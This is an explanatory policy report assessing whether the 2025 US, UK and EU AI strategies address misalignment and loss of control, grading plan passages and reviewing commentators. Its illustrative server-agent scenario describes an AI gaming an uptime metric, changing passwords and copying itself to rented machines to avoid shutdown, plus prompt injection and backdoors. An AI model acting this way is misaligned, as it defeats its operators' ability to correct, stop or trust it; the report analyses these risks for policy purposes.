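# Misalignment and loss of control in the 2025 AI strategies of the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union

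## What misalignment and loss of control mean, and which plans are examined

In 2025 the United Kingdom, the European Union and the United States each published a plan for building more artificial intelligence and using it more widely. The plans deal mostly with computing power, data, skills, investment and regulation. Researchers, and since 2023 governments, have worried that an AI system might pursue a goal its makers never intended (misalignment), or that people might lose the ability to steer it or switch it off (loss of control). This report examines whether the three plans address these concerns, in these words or any others, and, where they do not, why.

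### Two definitions

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals or follows rules of behaviour that its developers or users did not intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, contains the definition of loss of control that officials are most likely to recognise. The report is a scientific review that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, England. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, and those listed include the UK and the EU but not the United States. The report does not bind any of them. Its glossary describes a scenario in which general-purpose AI systems (those that can do many kinds of task, like the models behind chatbots) operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to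 regaining control". The chapter on the subject uses a slightly looser definition, which also covers cases where regaining control would be extremely costly.

Either way, this describes only severe cases. The plainer definition above also covers milder ones, such as a system that its operators need a week to stop. It is therefore more useful for assessing policy documents, because a government that wrote only about milder cases would still deserve credit.

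Bengio and colleagues set three conditions for loss of control. The system must have capabilities that could undermine human control, such as planning over long periods or evading monitoring. It must also have a propensity to use them that way, and people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity. Misalignment affects only the propensity, so a misaligned system can still be quite easy to stop. Based on evidence published before December 2025, they judged that existing systems lacked the necessary capabilities. They also found that experts disagree widely about the future, with some considering such scenarios implausible and others believing they could end in human extinction. Anyone writing a plan in 2025 would therefore have had to treat loss of control as a future risk.

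Misalignment was already observable by then, and it can arise in at least two ways. Developers may give a system a target that only approximates what they want, and the system then meets the target without doing what they intended. Or the target may be right, but the system may learn the wrong goal from its training. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place in a game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

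Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that people who write about losing control seldom explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, enough disruption can make people lose control without any AI system gaining it, and this can happen with ordinary AI. The definition is attractive as a general theory but too broad as a test for government plans, because nearly every sentence about faulty software or fragile infrastructure would count as a sentence about loss of control. Bengio and colleagues similarly set aside "passive" loss of control, in which society comes to rely on AI so heavily that human decisions stop mattering much. All three plans aim for wider use of AI, so a search that included the passive sense would match almost every page.

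Two points from Chin and colleagues are still useful. Control comes in degrees, and any statement about losing it has to specify who has lost it and at what level. Misalignment is also only one of several ways to lose control. Official definitions vary too, and the EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models has its own.

### One agent, five problems

Policy documents often conflate misalignment and loss of control with the more familiar problems of unreliability, misuse and poor security. An example helps to distinguish them. Suppose a company puts an AI agent in charge of its servers and gives it the objective of keeping the company's website online. (An agent, or agentic system, is an AI system that plans and acts over many steps to reach an objective it has been given.) The agent can restart machines, install updates, move data and rent extra capacity from a cloud provider.

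One night the agent installs an update on forty machines, misreads an error message on two of them and leaves those two switched off. It was doing the right job but did it badly, so this is a failure of reliability. Reliability is how consistently a system does its intended task under the conditions it was built for.

A week later, an employee who has just lost his job tells the agent to erase the backups, and it does. This is misuse, in which a person uses an AI system for a bad purpose and the system does what that person wants.

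Then a stranger hides a line of text in a web page, instructing the agent to send out the administrators' passwords. The agent reads the page while looking up an error code and sends them. Specialists call this prompt injection. It exploits a weakness in security, which means protection of a system, and of others, against people who attack, steal or misuse it. Security and misuse overlap, but both involve a human adversary.

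Misalignment can occur without an adversary. Suppose the developers trained the agent to raise the uptime figure on a dashboard, because that seemed a fair measure of whether a website works. The agent finds that removing a failing machine from the dashboard raises the figure faster than repairing the machine does, so every night it removes failing machines without error instead of repairing them. The agent is misaligned, but the company never loses control of it, because an engineer notices the problem, withdraws the agent's access and rewrites the target.

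Bengio and colleagues cite a real case of this kind, in which an early version of a leading chatbot told a user it could blackmail and ruin them. Nobody had intended such output, so the chatbot was misaligned, but it could not stop anyone from changing it.

Suppose the engineer now tries to withdraw the agent's access and fails, because the agent has changed the passwords and started a copy of itself on rented machines. An agent that is switched off cannot keep the uptime figure high, so avoiding shutdown also serves the target. Here misalignment has led to loss of control, and the setting matters as much as the faulty target. Bengio and colleagues point out that a system with access to cloud computing has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks. The evidence they reviewed on whether models can copy themselves to rented machines was mixed. Models could not reliably pass the identity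 checks that guard rented computing, but in one laboratory study a model copied what the test presented as its own code and weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) to new servers.

Loss of control can occur without misalignment. Suppose the founder of the company comes to believe that AI systems should be free of human interference, and orders the agent to lock out everybody, including the founder. The agent obeys. It is following its user's intention, but nobody can stop it any more. Bengio and colleagues consider this route possible, with malice or a conviction like the founder's as the motive, though they are unsure how common such motives are.

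The company can also lose control when the agent has no motive at all. In this version, the company dismisses the two engineers who understood the agent's permissions and loses the recovery keys while moving offices. The agent keeps the website online, which is a problem only once someone wants it to do something else. Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and here the company can no longer intervene. How serious this is depends on whose control is in question, since the cloud provider can presumably still cut the power. The case meets the plain definition of loss of control but falls well short of the one in the international report.

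The distinctions matter because the problems have different remedies. Better backups and more careful testing help with the unreliable agent, background checks and access rules with the vengeful employee, and filters on incoming text with the stranger. None of these measures would have revealed that the agent was gaming its dashboard, and they would have been little use once it had changed the passwords. A government can therefore write at length about reliable and secure AI without addressing either of the last two cases.

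### Official wording before 2025

Governments had words for this risk before they wrote their plans. The clearest American example is in *Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order defines a "dual-use foundation model" as one with at least tens of billions of parameters (learned numbers), broad training data and a wide range of uses. The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples of such a risk: making it much easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks; and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or concealment.

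The clause does not specify whether the model itself evades supervision or a person uses the model to evade it. The next sentence suggests a person, since it mentions safeguards meant to keep "users from taking advantage of the relevant unsafe capabilities". On a natural reading the clause covers both, so it includes loss of control with or without misalignment. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote in a commentary at the time that all three risks were "somewhat speculative", although the best models already showed early signs of the relevant abilities (CNAS, 2023).

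The definition had a practical use because the Biden administration also directed the Commerce Department to draw up guidelines for red-teaming (organised attempts to find a system's flaws), particularly for developers of dual-use foundation models. President Trump rescinded the order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the Congressional Research Service records in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

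According to Bengio and colleagues' summary, the Bletchley Declaration listed "issues of control" among the risks of the most advanced AI, alongside misuse and cybersecurity. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union all joined the declaration at the 2023 summit. They had therefore endorsed some wording for the risk about fourteen months before the first of the plans appeared, so a lack of vocabulary does not explain the gaps in those plans.

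### The three plans

The British plan was published first, on 13 January 2025, a week before the American order was revoked. Peter Kyle, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, commissioned the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), wrote its foreword and presented it to Parliament. But the government's website labels it an independent report, and its author, the technology entrepreneur Matt Clifford, writes in the first person and addresses fifty recommendations to the government as an outsider. The government responded separately. Only the foreword is written in a minister's voice, so any omission from the main text is primarily Clifford's.

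Its stated purpose is to increase the use of AI across the country to raise growth, provide jobs and improve everyday life. Clifford groups the recommendations under three goals: laying the foundations (computing power, data, talent and regulation), spreading AI through the public and private sectors, and making Britain "an AI maker, not an AI taker", with its own companies at the frontier.

The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) followed on 9 April. It is a communication, a document in which the Commission, the EU's executive, tells the European Parliament, the Council and two advisory committees what it intends to do. A communication creates no legal duties. The plan is not strictly a national one, since the EU is a union of 27 states and much of what the Commission proposes depends on their money and cooperation. The Commission wants the EU to become a global leader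 in AI and proposes action in five areas: computing infrastructure, data, the development and adoption of AI in strategic sectors, skills, and easier compliance with the rules.

Those rules are the AI Act, a binding law that entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Neither the American nor the British government had a comparable law. The Commission could therefore reasonably leave to the Act some issues that the other two governments would have had to include in their plans or leave out.

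The United States published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. President Trump had ordered the plan on 23 January, three days after revoking his predecessor's AI order, with a deadline of 180 days. *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists three authors: Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office; David Sacks, the president's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, acting as national security adviser. The plan's stated purpose is blunter than those of the UK and EU plans. According to the White House page for the plan, the country is in a race for "global dominance" in AI, and the plan is the roadmap for winning it. Its three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

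This plan is not law either. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery, in *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”*, describes the plan's contents as nonbinding policy goals, and most of them appear under the heading "Recommended Policy Actions". Bullock (2025) writes in *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, that the plan's value will depend on later executive orders and agency action. However, the plan comes from the White House itself and assigns named agencies tasks to lead. The first pillar of the plan, archived online as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), counts the rescission of the earlier Executive Order 14110 as progress, on the ground that the order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime".

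### Four grades

This report uses four grades, rather than a yes or no, to record what each plan contains. A government may use the technical term and do nothing, or fund useful research without saying why it might be needed. The example sentences in the table are invented.

| Grade | Test | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Named | The text contains a term for the risk | "We will study misalignment and loss of control in advanced AI." |
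| Described | The text sets out the risk in other words | "Some future systems may pursue aims that nobody gave them, or keep running when their operators try to stop them." |
| Served by a measure | The text proposes something that would help against the risk, but does not state the risk | "We will fund research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings, so that hospitals can adopt AI with confidence." |
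| Absent | None of the above | "We will build five data centres and train ten thousand engineers." |

The clause in Executive Order 14110 would count as "described" because it describes a model that evades human control by deception, though it uses neither "misalignment" nor "loss of control". A plan can earn different grades for misalignment and loss of control, so each needs its own.

The third grade is the easiest to apply too loosely, because a generous reader could argue that almost any spending on AI research might help against almost any risk. The server example suggests a stricter test, which is whether the measure would still help if there were no attacker, no ill-intentioned user and no simple malfunction. Research into what goes on inside a model passes, since it might show that the agent was chasing the dashboard figure, but a fund for firewalls does not. Passing the test does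 not establish motive, so the official who wrote the invented sentence about hospitals may have had misalignment in mind or may never have heard of it.

The grades are also not a strict ranking from good to bad, because a plan that mentions the risk in its preface but proposes nothing may do less about it than a plan that funds the right research for some other reason.

### Why a word search is not enough

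Searching the plans for "alignment" and "control" returns many passages, but most are unrelated to misalignment or loss of control. In the text that AGORA reproduces, most uses of "control" concern export controls on chips and chip-making equipment. "Alignment" appears in a passage on job training, in another on getting allies to match American trade restrictions, and in an instruction to test Chinese models for alignment with the talking points of the Chinese Communist Party. This last use is nearly the opposite of misalignment, since a model designed to repeat the party line is doing what its developers intended.

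Clifford's text for the UK government uses "control" to describe copyright holders deciding how others use their work, and calls for fewer "bureaucratic controls" on small purchases. The European Commission comes closer to the subject of misalignment when it refers to rules that ensure AI is "trustworthy and aligned with EU values", since Bengio and colleagues include values in their definition of alignment. But the Commission's sentence is about the single market and its safety rules, and a product can satisfy those rules while the AI system inside it pursues a goal its developers did not intend.

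A keyword search can also miss relevant passages, and this error is harder to notice because there is no result to check. A search for "misalignment" or "loss of control" would miss the third example in Executive Order 14110 and two of the invented sentences in the table, the one about systems that keep running and the one about hospitals. A search for "control" alone finds the American plan's one research item on the control of AI systems, but the reader then has to separate it from the references to export controls.

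## What the US plan says about unpredictable systems and control

The White House's *Winning the Race* (2025) contains only one research item on the control of AI systems, which takes up about half a page of the 23-page plan. No other part of the plan comes as close to addressing misalignment or loss of control, and most of the specialists who liked the plan singled this item out. Four other passages need to be assessed: the items on evaluations, incident response and the national security risks of frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability), and a sentence in the introduction.

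### Interpretability, control and robustness

The item's heading is "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". Interpretability is research into how a model's internal workings explain its behaviour. Robustness seems to mean mainly that a model keeps working properly when someone is trying to fool it, judging from the phrase "adversarial robustness" further down.

America's AI Action Plan argues for the research on the grounds that nobody understands the inner workings of frontier AI systems well. Technologists know in outline how large language models (the kind behind chatbots) work, but they often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. This makes it hard to predict how any specific system will behave, and therefore hard to use advanced AI in defence, national security or other work "where lives are at stake". The plan concludes that the country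 could make fuller use of AI in high-stakes national security work if researchers made breakthroughs on these problems.

A researcher worried about misalignment could agree with all of this up to the point about prediction. Developers who cannot explain a model's output also cannot check whether the model learned the goal they meant to teach it. For example, the game-playing agent that ran to the coin's old position seemed to have learned the intended goal until somebody moved the coin. But the researcher would then warn that the system might pursue something nobody asked for and might be hard to correct, whereas the plan warns that the armed forces will have trouble using it and that a useful tool will therefore go unused.

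This argument has some practical merit. Caleb Withers, a researcher at CNAS, wrote in a comment on the White House text that national security agencies have a crucial role in "sending a demand signal" for interpretable, controllable and robust systems. The Pentagon is a very large customer, so if it refuses to deploy systems whose behavior it cannot predict, developers have a commercial reason to make models more predictable, even if Pentagon officials are unfamiliar with misalignment.

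The plan then recommends three actions. In the first, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the Pentagon, would launch a technology development programme on interpretability, "AI control systems" and adversarial robustness. It would work with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. The second is to give interpretability, control and robustness priority in the government's forthcoming research strategy for AI. The third is a hackathon, in which several departments would invite academics to test AI systems for "transparency, effectiveness, use control, and security vulnerabilities".

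None of these actions has a budget or a date. *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*, an early assessment in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, warned that the research could end up as "little more than lip service".

Of the three strands of research, interpretability passes the test for "served by a measure". Adversarial robustness fails it, because it presupposes an adversary.

The phrase "AI control systems" is harder to judge because it has more than one meaning. Among safety researchers, AI control means safeguards that should hold even if a model is working against the people who run it, such as a second system that checks its actions. In ordinary engineering, a control system is anything that regulates a machine, such as a thermostat or an autopilot. The plan lists control beside interpretability and robustness, which are both properties people want AI systems to have, so the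 phrase presumably refers to control of AI rather than control by AI. If so, this strand passes too.

The term "use control" in the hackathon proposal may come from nuclear weapons engineering, where it covers the locks and codes that prevent unauthorized use of a weapon. The Energy Department, which is responsible for American warheads, is one of the proposed hosts. If the drafters did borrow the term, it concerns misuse, and it probably does not refer to preventing loss of control in any case.

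The item therefore earns "served by a measure" for both misalignment and loss of control. It does not earn "described" on misalignment, because a reader who had never heard of misalignment would not learn about it from the item. There is a case for "described", since unpredictable behaviour where lives are at stake sounds like the same worry, but a system can be misaligned and still predictable. The agent that removed failing machines from its dashboard did so every night and was entirely predictable once an engineer had noticed. An erratic agent may also be trying to do exactly what its developers want. The item closely resembles the invented sentence about hospitals in the table of grades, except that it concerns the Pentagon.

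The item just before it, "Advance the Science of AI", may even work against it. That item says the same research strategy should favour "new and transformative paradigms that advance the capabilities of AI". Some features of present systems make them fairly easy to supervise. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a Washington think tank, give the example of chain-of-thought, the text in which a model works through a problem in ordinary language before it answers. A new paradigm might lack that feature, and interpretability researchers would then have to start again on a more capable system that is harder to read. The plan does not discuss how the strategy should weigh the two priorities.

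### Evaluations and incident response

The next item, "Build an AI Evaluations Ecosystem", defines evaluations as how the industry assesses "the performance and reliability of AI systems". It lists five actions. NIST, the federal standards agency, would publish guidelines so that other agencies can test AI systems for their own missions and for compliance with existing law. Several science agencies would support research on how to measure and evaluate models. CAISI would bring officials and researchers together at least twice a year. The Energy Department and the National Science Foundation would pay for testbeds in fields such as agriculture, transport and healthcare. The Commerce Department would convene a consortium to develop new metrics that "promote the development of AI".

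A test of performance can miss misalignment completely. An evaluator using the measure its developers had chosen would have given the agent with the dashboard top marks. Only the second action, the general science of evaluation, is broad enough to produce a test that would catch misalignment, such as one that checks whether a model behaves differently when nobody seems to be watching. Because of that action, the item counts as "served by a measure" for misalignment, though weakly. For loss of control the grade is "absent", since nothing in the item concerns whether people could correct or stop a system.

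Even the weak grade depends on what evaluators choose to measure. In *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, a line-by-line review in his newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz called the item "good stuff" but mentioned a common worry that evaluations often end up only helping to build more capable systems. Transformer said that companies did not have to evaluate their models at all.

In its infrastructure pillar, the plan calls for preparation so that "if systems fail" the damage to critical services is small and help arrives quickly. It does not specify why a system might fail, so the phrase could cover an attack, a bug or an AI system acting on the wrong goal. The proposed actions, however, concern cybersecurity. NIST would work with the AI and security industries on standards and equipment for incident teams. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would revise its playbooks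 so that security chiefs consult their agency's chief AI officer and, where appropriate, CAISI. Defence and intelligence officials would encourage organisations to share information about vulnerabilities.

Such a team would not help against the agent with the dashboard, because a gamed metric does not look like an incident. It could help somewhat against the agent that changed the passwords and started a copy of itself on rented machines. That agent would look much like an intruder to the responders, who would cut its network access and cancel its credentials. The grade is therefore "absent" for misalignment and "served by a measure" for loss of control, at least in mild cases where the responders can still contain the agent.

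Specialists liked the item and wanted it to go further. Bullock saw it as preparation for "an AI emergency" that does not directly burden innovation. Christopher Covino of IAPS asked for a standing group to coordinate the federal response when an AI incident hits several sectors at once. Mowshowitz wanted officials to prepare for a much wider range of very serious incidents.

Discussions of the plan's safety content also mention two neighbouring items on cybersecurity, both of which concern attackers. The plan says AI in critical infrastructure should detect "performance shifts" and warn of data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from) and inputs crafted to fool the model. Monitoring for performance shifts would also catch ordinary malfunctions, but not the dashboard agent, whose measured performance went up.

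One recommendation for the Defense Department, however, could reduce human control. Once the department has successfully automated a workflow, it should "strive to permanently transition" that workflow to AI as quickly as practicable. How much control people have over a system depends partly on whether they keep the staff and access needed to take the work back, as the company that dismissed its two engineers found out. The plan calls for military AI to be secure and reliable, but it does not require that the transition be reversible.

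### Frontier models, American and foreign

The third pillar contains the plan's fullest statement of what might go wrong with the most powerful models. The plan warns that these models may soon create "novel national security risks" in areas "such as" cyberattacks and weapons development (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive), and that they may also bring new security vulnerabilities. It does not list loss of control among the risks.

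The list resembles the one in Biden's *Executive Order 14110*. Both include weapons and cyberattacks, but the new list has security vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses an attacker could exploit, where the order had the evasion of human control. This difference does not show that the drafters deleted an item from the order's list, because they may have written theirs from scratch.

America's AI Action Plan gives a reason for studying American models: because the United States leads in AI, the risks in its models are probably a "preview for what foreign adversaries will possess". This reasoning treats a model's danger as depending on who has it, and does not mention that a misaligned model would also be a problem for its owner.

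In response, CAISI would lead evaluations of frontier systems together with the developers and with agencies that know about weapons and cyber risks. It would also help build and update tests, and several agencies would recruit leading AI researchers. As written, the item is "absent" on both counts. The words "such as" leave CAISI free to add tests for loss of control, and its new staff might well want to, but the item doesn't require such tests, so this freedom hardly counts as a measure. Mowshowitz wrote that the stated concerns leave out the most important ones, but he praised the item anyway because "what matters is what we do".

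In this item the plan also comes closest to the idea that an AI system might act against the people using it. The plan calls for CAISI to examine adversaries' AI systems for "backdoors and other malicious behavior". A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model's maker, or someone who has tampered with it, can trigger with a particular input. If a power company ran a foreign model with a backdoor, the model would be following rules the company never intended. This is a question of security, because somebody did intend those rules and the remedy is to find out what that person did. The order to look for malicious behaviour applies only to foreign systems.

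Techniques for finding triggers that foreign developers have hidden could also help testers find tendencies that American developers never knew about, but the plan includes no instruction to use them this way.

### The introduction

Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio set out principles for the whole plan in its two-page introduction. The third is that the United States must keep malicious actors from misusing or stealing its technology and "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". They add that this "will require constant vigilance". AGORA's copy of the plan begins at the first pillar and omits these pages.

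The sentence separates risks that come from malicious people from risks that come "from AI". It is the only general statement in the plan that plainly leaves room for a danger with no adversary behind it. The grade is still "absent" for both misalignment and loss of control, because the plan does not assign the monitoring of unforeseen risks to an agency, and the sentence would fit mass unemployment or a new kind of fraud equally well. Somebody doing that monitoring could notice a misaligned system, but if that were enough for "served by a measure", nearly every government document on technology would pass.

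In the principle just before it, the three men write that AI systems must be free from ideological bias and designed "to pursue objective truth". The recommendation that carries this out is narrower. It would have the government buy only from developers whose systems are free from "top-down ideological bias". Withers pointed out in his comments on the White House text that the words "top-down" are important, because a model's leanings often emerge in training without a deliberate choice by the developer. The words limit the rule to deliberate bias, so it does not cover unintended bias, which would be a mild form of misalignment.

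### Counting the words

A count of six words in the full text, leaving out the table of contents, gives the following result.

| Word | Uses | What they refer to |
|---|---|---|
| "Control" and its forms | 26 | Export and technology controls (19); AI systems (4); access to federal data (2); ownership of defence suppliers (1) |
| "Alignment" | 3 | Chinese models and Communist Party talking points; workforce investments; allies' export policies |
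| "Safety" | 1 | "Safety-critical" uses of AI |
| "Oversight" | 0 | |
| "Autonomous" | 2 | Drones; a Defense Department proving ground |
| "AGI" | 0 | |

The plan applies the word "control" to AI systems four times, once in the research item's heading and once in each of that item's three actions. One of these is the hackathon's "use control", so probably only three clearly concern people's control over an AI system. The plan also uses the verb "align" several times, about power markets, apprenticeships and trade partners, but never about a model's goals.

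The US plan does not use the terms "artificial general intelligence" or "AGI", which usually mean AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, or "superintelligence", the usual word for AI that far exceeds human ability. Congressional Democrats used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in their statement attacking the plan. Mowshowitz reports that Peter Wildeford of IAPS remarked that this was one more mention than in the plan.

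The low count for "safety" partly reflects the renaming of CAISI, which had the word in its name until the administration changed it. The plan gives CAISI a leading part in evaluating models and mentions it 17 times, by IAPS's count. The low count is therefore weaker evidence than the complete absence of "oversight", which no renaming explains. The plan covers how agencies should buy, test and protect AI and train people to use it, but not how a person should supervise an AI system while it works, even though it recommends permanently handing over military workflows.

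### Why readers disagreed

Commentators who read these passages in the same week reached verdicts that seem hard to reconcile. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that studies severe risks from AI, credited the plan with "a surprisingly strong focus on AI safety" in its newsletter issue *The AI Action Plan*. Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the same risks, told Transformer that the plan was a "missed opportunity" to talk explicitly about loss of control.

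The Center for AI Safety backed its verdict with a list of eight items. One is the research on interpretability, control and robustness. Two others, evaluations and incident response, each help a little against either misalignment or loss of control. The other five address attackers, misuse and foreign rivals: cybersecurity for critical infrastructure, secure design, checks on where exported chips end up, the national security risks of frontier models, and biosecurity. The Center for AI Safety therefore uses "AI safety" to cover most of the serious harm that AI could do, and in that sense its verdict is fair. The newsletter's editors also objected to parts of the plan, including its hostility to state laws and its talk of a race, but not to its silence about loss of control.

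Kleinman's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, had made more specific requests in its *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025), dated 14 March. The document responded to the government's call for ideas, which more than 10,000 people and organisations answered, according to CSET. It proposed a moratorium on future systems with "the potential to escape human control", including systems that can improve or copy themselves, and a compulsory off-switch on all advanced AI. The institute presented these as ways to protect the presidency, evidently to suit its audience. The plan contains nothing equivalent to either proposal.

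The two organisations agreed more than their headlines suggested. The Center for AI Safety called the policies "a great step in the right direction", and Kleinman used almost the same words about parts of the plan before adding that it was "at best a start". In terms of the four grades, the Center correctly credited measures that serve, and Kleinman correctly pointed out that the drafters had neither named nor described the risk.

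Joe O'Brien of IAPS welcomed the research programme and hoped it would extend to how AI systems interact with one another. He and his colleague Oliver Guest also objected that the focus on a race with China downplays "a possible shared competitor", namely powerful AI systems outside any human's control. Mowshowitz thought the plan was good, but noted that it does not mention loss of control and that its drafters want control research in order to get more ordinary use out of AI.

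Noticing the gap did not require an interest in AI safety. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, agrees with the White House that detailed regulation is the wrong approach. But Pethokoukis (2025), in *Trump’s New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient*, called the plan "conspicuously silent" on artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. He worried about machines that might one day outthink their creators and "take actions contrary to their wishes". That phrase uses no technical vocabulary, and including it would have earned a plan the grade "described". A commentary in the insurance trade press, Insurance Journal's *‘AI Action Plan’ Does Not Address AGI, Superintelligence, or Alternate Intelligence* (2025), starts from the plan's own premise that people cannot see inside present models. It argues that more powerful models will make this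 problem worse, and that the White House left this out.

Some careful readers did not mention the gap. CSET's summary ended by listing only solar power, wind power and immigration as notable omissions. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, commended the research item as necessary "to help us deal with powerful AI systems". Its main complaint on safety was that the White House had not required developers to report publicly on their safety tests. Anthropic had just won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, which may have made it more polite.

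It remains disputed whether a government has to state a risk if it is already paying for research that would help. Mowshowitz thinks the wording matters little because results follow from actions. He is largely right about interpretability, since a method that shows a model's goals works equally well whether the Pentagon paid for it to make drones dependable or to catch a hidden goal.

But a programme's purpose also determines when its managers can stop. If the aim is a system that officers are willing to use, they can stop once it behaves predictably in trials, and a model that behaved well only in trials would pass. The omission matters more for loss of control than for misalignment, because several of the possible remedies are hard to justify without citing the risk of losing control. Guest and O'Brien at IAPS suggested that the United States and China might agree to keep AI systems reasoning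 in human language, so that people can continue to follow what the systems are doing. Neither government has much reason to offer its rival such an agreement unless both first acknowledge a shared danger.

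## What the UK plan says about agentic systems and AI safety

Matt Clifford, who wrote the UK government's plan, uses the word "safety" far more often than the White House does. He predicts AI systems that act on their own to reach an objective, and he recommends more money for a public institute that studies loss of control. But he never states in the plan that such a system might pursue the wrong objective or resist correction.

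### Systems that pursue an objective

The plan comes closest to discussing misalignment and loss of control in its third part, on building British AI companies. Clifford expects agentic systems "very soon", and defines one as a system that is given an objective and can then "reason, plan and act to achieve it". He adds that today's familiar chatbots give only a hint of what is coming. His definition is good and fits the agent that looked after a company's servers.

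Clifford then turns to the economy, where he writes that the consequences "could be enormous". He says that the people and countries who decide how these systems operate and "what values they reflect" will have huge influence over everybody's lives, and concludes that Britain needs frontier companies of its own. He does not ask here what happens if a system's objective is wrong, or if the system reaches it by means nobody wanted, as a researcher worried about misalignment would.

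The remark about values is the closest he comes to discussing misalignment, but he assumes that whoever builds a system can choose its values. The developers of the server agent also chose values for it, but it ended up with different ones. The passage is therefore classified as "absent" for both misalignment and loss of control, though one more sentence could have changed that.

Clifford does fear another kind of loss of control, from Britain to other countries and their companies. He warns that decisions about science, technology and work may be "made entirely outside our borders". Recommendation 50 therefore proposes a unit called UK Sovereign AI, which would invest in AI companies and secure British influence over the governance of frontier AI in return. Ministers could use that influence to make a company more careful. British ownership alone would not help, since a British AI agent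 can game a dashboard as easily as an American one, so this recommendation is rated "absent" too.

### The asymmetric bet

The plan's case for spending is that the risks of "underinvesting and underpreparing" seem much greater than the risks of doing too much. Clifford concedes that nobody knows what AI will look like in ten years, but in his judgement experts on balance expect rapid progress to continue.

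Clifford calls investing in AI "a crucial asymmetric bet" because investing too much wastes some money, while investing too little could exclude a country from what may be the most important technology of the time. If progress slows, a country that invested heavily will have bought more computing power than it needed, but it can still use today's models and employ the people it trained. If progress continues, that country will have a stake in the technology and some say in how it develops, while a country that held back will have to accept what others decide.

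Loss of control, if it is a real danger, would arise mainly if AI progress continues. Clifford expects investment to pay off best in that same case, so counting the danger would make his best outcome look worse, and a large enough danger could make investing the worse choice. He gives no sign of having counted it. He doesn't list the risks of investing too much, and the only disappointment he discusses is slower progress. The word "underpreparing" could cover preparing too little for accidents as well as for markets, but the sentences that follow are about infrastructure, talent and having a stake.

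There is a reasonable case for leaving loss of control out of the plan. Clifford describes Britain as a medium-sized country with little money to spare. If an American or Chinese developer lost control of a very powerful model, people in Britain would suffer whether or not their government had built data centres, so the danger is not a reason for or against building them. A stake in a frontier company might even reduce the danger slightly.

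However, the defence covers only dangers from abroad. Clifford also wants public services to adopt AI quickly, on a scale of "tens or hundreds of millions of citizen interactions". If an agent in a benefits office changed its own permissions, the damage would depend on how much of the office's work it was doing and whether anyone could take over that work. This part of the risk grows with adoption, so it doesn't cancel out. If the plan succeeded and British companies reached the frontier, Britain's contribution to the global danger would also no longer be negligible.

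Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, made a similar comparison when he launched the plan in *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan* (Starmer, 2025). He said that people too often miss a massive opportunity because of "fears of a small risk", and that the "far bigger risk" was being left behind. He was talking about caution in public services, so it would be unfair to treat this as his estimate of the risk of loss of control. Earlier in the speech, he acknowledged that experts warn about safety risks, without saying which, and promised to "make sure this technology is safe".

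*Throwing Caution to the Wind*, a commentary on the law and policy website Just Security, criticised the plan's appetite for risk. It objected that Clifford put speculative future benefits ahead of foreseeable harm to human rights. It also raised concerns about privacy, data centres' use of energy and water, and accountability "when things go horribly wrong". But its main doubt about taking these risks was that AI might soon plateau, which gave it little reason to ask whether people could still switch the technology off.

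### What the recommendations would do

At the end of the plan's first part, Clifford writes that the government must protect citizens from "the most significant risks presented by AI" and foster public trust, with particular attention to marginalised groups, but without blocking AI's potential. He does not list the risks, though the reference to marginalised groups suggests that he had biased decisions in mind, among other things. Like the American sentence about unforeseen risks, the quoted phrase is too general to count as a mention of misalignment or loss of control, so the grade for both is "absent".

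In Recommendation 23, Clifford asks the government to support and grow the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and to expand its research on "model evaluations, foundational safety and societal resilience". He does not explain what the evaluations should look for or what "foundational safety" means. He argues that AISI was the first such institute to test frontier models before release, that its success gives Britain international influence, and that it needs continued investment to stay a world leader and attract the best researchers. He does not include any harm that the research might prevent among these reasons.

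The institute's remit fills part of the gap. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) made loss of control one of four priorities for early evaluations, including tests of whether a model can deceive its operators or adapt to their attempts to intervene. Such tests would be useful even without an attacker, an ill-intentioned user or a malfunction, so this report rates Recommendation 23 as "served by a measure" for both misalignment and loss of control.

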